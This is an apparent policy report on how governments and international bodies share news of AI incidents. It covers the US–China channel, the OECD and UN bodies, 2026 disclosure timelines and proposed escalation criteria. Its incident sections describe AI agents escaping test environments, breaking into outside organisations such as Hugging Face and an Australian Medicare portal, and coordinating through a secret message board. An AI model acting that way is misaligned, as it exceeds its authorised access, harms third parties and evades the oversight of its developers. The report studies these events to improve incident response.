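| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
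| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The two names probably cover the same incidents, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, although the literal meaning would exclude most existing systems.

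In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said each country would use the channel to quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

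### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not describe the guardrails or say when officials would negotiate them. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

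Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was open or to have published rules for it. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue's November exchange was a separate meeting of officials or only part of the presidents' conversation. The presidents expect to meet again in Florida in December.

### What the governments have not settled

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Bessent's original proposal covered threats to national security. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts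 down a hospital. An agent that entered a government website without permission and changed nothing would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's, although it could be an important near miss.

Under the health rules, the state where an outbreak occurs must report it. In the AI channel Bessent describes, the country whose model was involved would report the incident, wherever the harm happened. This makes sense when the developer has the records of what the model did, but works less well when the victim finds out first. If a Chinese agency traced an intrusion to an American AI agent, it could presumably use the channel to ask the United States about it, but neither announcement requires a reply.

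It is even harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lee and Hedlin point out that developers see much less of how people use these models. A Chinese company might not know that a criminal in a third country had used its model in an attack, so the Chinese government would have nothing to report.

The governments also have not named the offices that would send and receive reports. Bessent's Treasury led the negotiations for the United States, but the main federal body that tests AI models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. According to Lee and Hedlin, the centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China has no single equivalent. Triolo suggested that technical staff could run the channel from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. These staff would need enough authority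 to reach a minister quickly, even at a weekend.

The announcements also don't require AI companies to supply information, and they include no plan to publish anything or tell other countries. On a literal reading of Bessent's description, the US might tell China about an American model that disabled a hospital in São Paulo without either government telling Brazil.

### Reassuring a rival and warning the world

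These gaps make more sense if the channel is mainly meant to prevent a conflict. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A quick message could help even if no other country learned of it.

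The receiving government would still have to believe the message, and a government that had ordered a cyberattack would also find it convenient to blame a runaway agent. To show that the intrusion was an accident, the reporting government might have to hand over records of the agent's instructions and actions, which could reveal how to get around the model's safeguards. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. US officials will probably be reluctant to send technical details, because American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of systematically copying the abilities of American models.

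Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have a poor record. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, so better equipment would not have helped.

### Should reporting duties or regular contact come first?

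As Lee and Hedlin warn, the channel will carry few reports until AI companies are required to report incidents to their own governments. For now, a company's report to California would reach Beijing only if state officials forwarded it to Washington and federal officials then chose to share it with China. Triolo agrees that domestic reporting has to come first, followed by a shared threshold for notifying the other country.

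The argument is stronger for the United States than for China, where cybersecurity rules should at least alert the government to large data leaks. According to Lee and Hedlin, officials from the internet regulator and the economic planning commission have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, but discussing a model's release is different from being able to test it.

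Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that, without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first step was to discuss how each country sees the risks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says such a mechanism requires the two governments only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Two officials could exchange telephone numbers within a week, without waiting for new reporting laws, which could take years.

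The failure of the 2024 Geneva talks suggests that contact between the US and China may not grow by itself. Partly because of that failure, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices rather than a negotiation, and would exclude export controls. This would at least give the participants something to discuss at each meeting, whether or not an incident had happened.

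A Cold War arrangement supports both arguments. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices that send each other notices about missiles and other weapons. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. This gave staff at both ends constant practice, which supporters of regular contact want. But they had so much to send because treaties specified what each government must report. If the AI channel carries only serious incidents, months may pass without a message, and the officials who set it up may have moved to other jobs before anyone needs it.

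The two governments could start with test messages and a list of contacts while they work on reporting rules. That would let either government deny responsibility for an attack or ask an urgent question. It would do little to reveal near misses, because governments would often not know about them.

### The network of AI institutes

The next candidate, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes more countries but not China. Governments that had created public institutes to test AI systems launched it in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

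The new name accurately describes the network's work. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, for example to see whether AI agents behave safely in different languages. The network does not appear to require members to tell each other about incidents, or to have an emergency system like those at WHO and the IAEA.

Some institutes handle confidential information together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, with the companies' agreement, and then published reports on the results. If a company reported an incident to one institute in confidence, that institute would probably need the company's permission to share the report with the rest of the network, unless a law allowed it to.

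WHO often has to rely on a government to confirm a rumour, but the institutes can test some claims themselves. If an outside researcher claims that a chatbot will help users break into a power station, an institute can buy access to the chatbot and try to reproduce the result. If it succeeds, it can warn its partners based on its own test. This works only for flaws that testers can reproduce. To find out what an agent did inside a company's servers, an institute needs the company's records.

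National cyber-emergency teams may be a better existing route for AI incidents that involve hacking. They warn one another about attacks, and many label their messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary system that tells recipients how widely they may share information. A red label restricts a message to the people who received it, while a "clear" label allows publication. A team can therefore send details in confidence and release a safer version later. China's and Japan's national teams both belong to an Asia-Pacific group of such teams. However, these teams look for attackers and security flaws, so a report that a model had deceived its developer might not seem relevant to them.

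### The OECD's database and its reporting form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software scans news articles from around the world, picks out those about harm from AI and groups those that cover the same event. The OECD defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the database can include near misses if journalists write about them.

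Anyone can search the database, including a foreign health ministry or a rival AI company. But it contains only what the press has reported, and press coverage is a poor guide to danger. The press may publish hundreds of articles about a celebrity deepfake and none about a serious failure inside a laboratory. Journalists can also be wrong about whether AI caused an event.

The scanning resembles WHO's search for outbreaks, but the OECD has no procedure for asking a government or company to confirm an AI incident. Where an article would lead WHO to investigate, the OECD only adds an entry to its database.

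In February 2025 the OECD also published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists 29 pieces of information that a report could contain, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system. Seven of them are mandatory. A shared format would make reports from different countries easier to compare. But California's law requires only four items, so a Californian report could omit most of what the OECD lists.

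The framework provides a reporting form but does not designate anyone to receive it. Governments may adopt it for their own reporting systems, but it does not oblige anyone to report an incident or to share a completed form with another country. It could still be useful in the US–China channel, where the two sides will need to agree on what a message should contain, though they might not want to use a form from an organisation that China does not belong to.

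### The G7's company reports

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. One of its 11 actions asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents with one another, governments and researchers. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks. The OECD published the first 20 sets of answers in April 2025.

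The reporting framework does not collect incident reports. A company may describe how it would detect and handle an incident, but need not list past ones. It writes its own answers for publication, so it has good reason to leave out anything embarrassing. A regulator may notice from the answers that a company has no clear plan for telling affected countries, but would not learn from them that a model escaped last week.

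### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations has the broadest membership, so it seems the obvious place for a worldwide channel. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

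The panel's main task is to summarise existing research in an annual report, without prescribing policies. It can use published evidence that a government would rather ignore, so it depends less on official sources than the US–China channel does. But it cannot demand records from a company or an explanation from a government, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its annual report could explain why a certain type of agent keeps escaping its test environment, but would come too late to warn a hospital that is under attack.

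The Global Dialogue lets countries without large AI companies put questions to those that have them. A minister could raise an incident in a speech there, but the Dialogue has no secure system for sending details and no officials on duty between meetings.

The United States would probably oppose giving either body a larger role. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the State Council's announcement, China's foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington may accept a private channel with Beijing because it gives no authority to an international body.

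### Public databases and private channels

The table compares the arrangements using the same questions. The entries for the US–China channel are based on the announcements and Bessent's description because the governments have published no detailed rules.

| Arrangement | Who may send a report | Who receives it | Confidential? | What becomes public | Unofficial sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
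| US–China channel | Either government, about its own country's models | The other government | Probably | No plan announced | No rule |
| Institutes' network | Member institutes, if they choose | Other members | Depends on agreements with companies | Some test results and methods | Members can test public models themselves |
| Cyber-emergency teams | Any team | Teams the sender chooses | The sender's label sets the limits | Some warnings | Yes |
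| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news | Everyone | No | All entries | Relies on the press |
| G7 reporting framework | AI companies, about their general practices | Everyone | No | Companies' answers | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | No procedure for incident reports | No designated recipient | No procedure | The panel's reports and accounts of the dialogue | The panel can use published research |

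The OECD's database is open to everyone but contains no confidential material, so it cannot reveal an incident that a company has kept quiet. The US–China channel could carry confidential material, but only to one other government, and nobody has promised to publish even a summary.

In health, WHO both scans the press and asks governments about what it finds. Nobody appears to connect these two steps for AI. No international office is responsible for taking an entry from the OECD's database and asking the US or Chinese government whether it is true. American officials who read about a Chinese model in the press could use the channel to ask about it, but they would have no duty to tell anyone what they learned.

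Information does not flow from the two governments to the OECD either. If they established through their channel that an AI agent had caused a blackout that newspapers blamed on hackers, they would not have to tell the OECD. The OECD's software would probably not list the blackout as an AI incident, because no article had mentioned AI.

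## How did governments and the public learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

Developers, victims or journalists disclosed most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026. The clearest exception was in Spain, where somebody reported a breach to a regulator and the regulator told the public. Many of the incidents involved AI agents getting into the computers of outside organisations. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software and often the internet.

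The first table gives the dates for four well-documented cases and one from the autumn.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
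| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | August, by the 12th | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Security researcher's agent, WorkOS | 25 October | Unclear | Noticed it on 30 October | November | WorkOS and the press |

The second table shows the delays between these dates in days. Where only the month is known, the delay is given as a range that allows for any day in that month. The Anthropic figures are for its earliest incident.

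| Incident | Event to developer knowing | Developer knowing to affected party told | Event to affected party told | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Gemini | About 50–90 | Unknown | Unknown | 110–140 |
| Medicare | 43–54 | 29–40 | 83 | 97 |
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 9 | 5; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| WorkOS | Unclear | Unclear | 5 (found it itself) | 7–36 |

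### Hugging Face announced the attack first

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI learned of the attack from this announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. It then discovered that its own agents were responsible, according to its technical report. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. The next day staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of these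 credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were exceeding their limits. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of them using the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led responders to agents probing the research network during a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software Artifactory. It reported a flaw in the software to its maker on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. AI reporting laws would probably not have required a report at this point, because no serious harm had occurred yet.

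The public got the details in stages. OpenAI (2026) added on 28 July that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. At a security conference on 5 August, it first described the secret message board that the agents had used to cooperate. Its full report came out on 26 August, with an analysis by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the missed signals in May and June.

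### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic started reviewing its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It checked 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises run with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, and had been wrongly told that they had no internet access.

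Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. When it published the report three days later, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. At one of the three, Claude had accessed a live database with several hundred rows of data. The victims might never have found out without Anthropic's review, which the company had no reason to start until OpenAI's public disclosure.

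Google's incidents came to light through the same chain of events but took much longer to become public. In late July, Irregular told the AI companies concerned that their models had reached the internet during its tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords until one worked. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

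Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google did not think the public needed to know, because the model had done no damage and stopped after identifying its targets as real. The company compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak, because companies that run bug bounties have agreed to be tested, whereas Gemini was treating its target as a fictional company. If Google had told the public, AI developers who were not Irregular's clients could have checked their own tests for the same mistake.

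Meta disclosed a similar incident in an Irregular test, and Anthropic later reported a fourth case of its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta said its model had not escaped from a secure test environment.

Public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack reached all of OpenAI's competitors on the same day. A confidential report to a regulator would probably not have had the same effect, because the regulator would have had to think of warning those companies and been allowed to do so.

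### An email to a public inbox

The Medicare breach also came to light because of the Hugging Face attack, which led OpenAI to review old records of its agents' activity. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending could not get the data it was looking for, so it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

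Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September, Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for members of the public to report security flaws.

| Date in September | What happened |
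|---|---|
| 11 | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 | Staff begin to check whether the flaw is real |
| 15 | They confirm it, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 17 | The minister's senior advisers receive a briefing |
| 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out |
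| 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The portal stayed online with the flaw for 88 days after the agent found it, including at least 34 days after OpenAI's security team knew. A criminal could have found the same way in during that time, however harmless the original intrusion was.

OpenAI's delay was much longer than the government's, but the government also spent nine days forwarding the matter internally. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact and treated it mainly as a software flaw to verify and repair. When a ministerial staffer asked on 19 September whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, the agency's head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, replied that nobody had.

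Some officials also wanted to control the news. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes how OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and set up its own reporting framework. On 18 September, a staffer noticed that the company planned to publish disclosure-ready incidents within six business days. McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the portal "without mutual agreement". Albanese announced the breach six days later, at a press conference in New York. Fear that OpenAI would speak first may have hastened the announcement.

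### What the Australian hearing established

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company apologised publicly within days. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that chief executive Sam Altman did not attend. A separate Senate inquiry had also asked to hear from him.

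Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon admitted OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to share partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

So a foreign government learned of a breach of its own system because the company responsible chose to tell it, and chose when. Kwon said OpenAI would use the right channels in future so that several parts of a government would find out. There is no mention of a warning from the US government in his evidence or in Information Age's description of the emails from the first nine days. The US government had no clear duty to send a warning, even if it knew of the breach.

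Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome one, and Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company would notify the Australian authorities within days even without one. Anthropic also said it had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none, but the committee had no obvious way to check this because the evidence is in the company's own records.

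### Cases from the autumn

OpenAI kept finding old incidents. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). On 16 October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two as "critical", but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

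OpenAI reacted faster when an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, announcing a pause in some of its work within five days. The long delays may therefore partly reflect a backlog, though one quick announcement is not much evidence of a lasting change.

The WorkOS case shows that an AI incident need not involve a large AI company. A security researcher was testing ARTEX, a freely available AI hacking tool, when it got out of the test environment and copied customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, five days after the first confirmed access and after the copying had finished. The researcher then came forward, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). WorkOS and an outside firm checked his technical evidence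 and confirmed that his tool was responsible. If he had kept quiet, WorkOS would have known about the theft but might not have learned that a runaway test caused it.

On 13 November the FBI published a warning that criminals had been using the AI tool ARTEX in attacks since at least August, including attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which they stole the data of about 67,000 people. Because the warning was public, a bank in any country could act on it. Eleven days later the press reported a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA, and IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) relays a report that the attackers are believed to have used ARTEX. The date of the break-in has not been confirmed, so we cannot tell whether the warning came in time to help.

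In Britain, an attack in late November locked people out of online benefit and pension services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026) summarises his remarks. The public learned that there were many reports and that the number was rising, but not what the reports contained.

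### Did confidential reports play any part?

A confidential report contributed to publication in one of the four main cases. OpenAI's email to Services Australia led to the prime minister's announcement two weeks later, but Services Australia received it as the victim, not as a regulator of AI companies. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement does not seem to have helped identify OpenAI's agents, since the two companies worked that out between themselves. Anthropic's account mentions no report to a regulator. Google informed federal authorities, but the public learned of the Gemini incident because of a newspaper.

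The companies may also have reported some of these incidents to the EU's AI Office, but outsiders cannot tell because such reports are confidential. If the companies did report them, no public evidence suggests that this sped up disclosure.

The Spanish case went differently. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged into a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The organisation reported the breach to Spain's data protection authority, and *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) notes that the authority itself announced it. European privacy law normally gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, whether a person or a machine caused it. That older duty led to a public warning about an AI agent, but it would not apply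 if an agent broke into a system holding no personal data.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, obtained some information by investigating OpenAI. He formally demanded information from the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of these cases public. The suit also alleges that OpenAI answered his demand with a 14-page letter about matters it had already disclosed and did not provide the documents he wanted. OpenAI denies neglecting safety, and no court has tested the figures.

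Bonta's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws. California's AI reporting law is probably too narrow to have given him most of this information, so he had to ask for it.

International bodies had no visible part in revealing any of these incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, is dated a month after Anthropic announced the breaches. It carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the international network of such institutes, but it learned of the Medicare incident from its own government. The US–China channel did not yet exist when the main cases became public, and it would not have covered Australia.

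### What this evidence leaves out

Somebody disclosed each of these cases. Neither table can include incidents that nobody noticed or that everyone involved kept quiet about, so the real record is worse than the tables show, by an unknown amount.

The same limit applies to larger collections. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has compiled a list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) gives the median time from the first action to disclosure as 70 days. Incidents that are still secret have no disclosure date, so they cannot lengthen that median. Only 24% of the public accounts fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

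No one knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. Many of these may be trivial or duplicates, so the total is a poor guide to how many serious cases remain hidden.

Comparing companies by their known incidents is risky because the number found depends partly on how hard each company looks. OpenAI accounts for many of the known incidents, but it has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records. A company that has disclosed nothing may have safer agents, or it may not have looked for incidents.

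## What alert routes have been proposed for AI, and would the health and nuclear designs work there?

Several groups have proposed ways to warn other countries about AI incidents, so that warnings no longer depend on a company's goodwill or a newspaper's sources. Most proposals cover only part of the route from a confidential report to a public alert.

### What the proposals cover

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's inspections rather than its accident warnings. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that an international authority should inspect the most powerful AI systems and restrict their deployment. Their proposal aimed to prevent accidents and did not set out how governments would warn each other if one happened.

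The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, came closer to proposing an alert system. In a statement from Venice in September 2024, the participants asked states to set up authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body to bring them together. States would also agree on "tripwires", signs of danger that call for action, but the statement set no deadline for warnings. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

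The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) connects incident reports with "red lines", the risks that governments would agree to treat as unacceptable. Red lines set the threshold, and monitoring real incidents provides the evidence for refining and enforcing it. Chatham House, a British policy institute, wants UN offices to keep ready-made tools for particular crises, such as one involving AI-enabled biological weapons, so that governments can act before they agree on a comprehensive treaty. It accepts that using the tools would still take political will.

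The forum post *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that, if an incident seems to have a foreign connection, governments exchange limited evidence through an agreed technical channel before anyone publicly blames another country. They would have to justify any secrecy by a specific risk and review it later. The nuclear Convention has no such review, so technical details can stay confidential indefinitely.

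Other proposals concern the form of a report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes that standards bodies such as the UN's International Telecommunication Union write common reporting rules. Countries can adapt the form in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* to their own laws.

Two proposals are much more detailed. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) work out when an incident should be reported to other countries. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) designs a national reporting system for the United States.

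| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | Incidents and agreed tripwires | National authorities, which an international body would bring together | None | Not specified |
| Forum post on the first 72 hours | A plausible foreign connection | Technical contacts in the other country | Before any public accusation | Secrecy needs a specific reason and later review |
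| National incident regime | Any event that weakens a company's safety argument | A government agency | 24 hours | Not specified |
| International escalation framework | Eight criteria | Other countries and AI developers, but no named office | None | Not specified |

Neither of the two detailed proposals gives an international body the power to publish a warning over a government's objection. Gomez and colleagues leave institutions and legal powers to later work, and Ortega's plan does not extend beyond the national agency.

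### A national duty to report

A government cannot report an incident it has not been told about, so a global alert route would first need something like Ortega's system. He models it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

Before releasing an advanced AI system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. The company might claim, for example, that the system cannot help someone without security expertise attack the electricity grid. After release, any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident. If the company found that a user was learning from the system how to attack a substation, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the power supply was not disrupted.

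This definition covers near misses, as American nuclear rules do. In 2024 a power company had to report that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down. The definition should also save time, because the AI company has already worked out which discoveries would undermine its argument.

The agency would coordinate any emergency response and could investigate the model. It could then order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards. Competitors would therefore learn from an incident even if the public never heard of it, whereas a confidential report to California does not ensure that they would.

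A company could reduce its duty to report by claiming less, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. His plan also covers only systems available to the public. As proposed, it would not have covered the best-known incident of 2026, in which agents taking part in a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Ortega considers it possible for the government to extend the plan to internal use.

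### Eight criteria for involving other countries

Gomez and colleagues reviewed the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the incident rules of other fields, including the health Regulations and the nuclear Convention. They think a country should involve others only when it cannot handle an incident alone. That may be because people in several countries have already suffered harm, because stopping the harm requires action abroad, or because permanent damage in one country affects others.

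Their flow chart has three outcomes. *Escalate* means countries mobilise for a joint response. *Alert* means others receive information or offer help, for example when developers learn that a safeguard like theirs has failed elsewhere. *Discard* means no international action, though national authorities may still act. The middle outcome resembles the intermediate alert that governments refused to let WHO issue.

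An official would work through these criteria in order:

1. *Was AI a causal factor?* If the evidence is weak, the official keeps the case open and looks for more.
2. *Is the system in scope?* Many laws exclude military systems, but this framework excludes nothing.
3. *Has an immediate trigger occurred?* There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer that cannot confirm its ability to correct or shut down a system. Any of these leads straight to escalation.
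4. *Is the incident part of a pattern?* The official looks for recent incidents with the same root cause and assesses them as a group. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of use and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. *Has severe harm occurred?* Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale leads to escalation.
6. *Does the spread call for international coordination?* Confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if containing it requires action abroad. Other cross-border spread leads to an alert.
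7. *Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?* If so, the official escalates.
8. *Was there a near miss?* An alert follows if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

The third criterion is based on WHO's list of four diseases that governments must always report. The fourth is adapted from an EU rule that requires financial companies to add up computer failures that have the same cause and occur within six months.

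For irreversible harm, Gomez and colleagues separate four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology, and restoring the affected society. At each stage, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. They relate it to the overall damage by

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* is the cost per affected organisation or person, *N* is how many there are, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of getting things working again in some new form. Suppose an attack costs 200 hospitals $1 million each and 30% of the damage is permanent. The first term is then $60 million.

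Officials would rarely know *D* on the first day, so they would use the worst value that fits the early evidence. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when a decision could allow permanent damage and better information is coming, it is worth giving up something to keep other options open.

Criterion 6 could produce many false alarms because it counts any harm that has occurred in two countries, however small. Taken literally, it would call for an international response to a chatbot error that cost one customer in France and another in Belgium ten euros each. The flow chart sets no minimum level of harm, though users could add one because the framework lets them adjust the thresholds.

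### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, most of them from the AI Incident Database, a public collection.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
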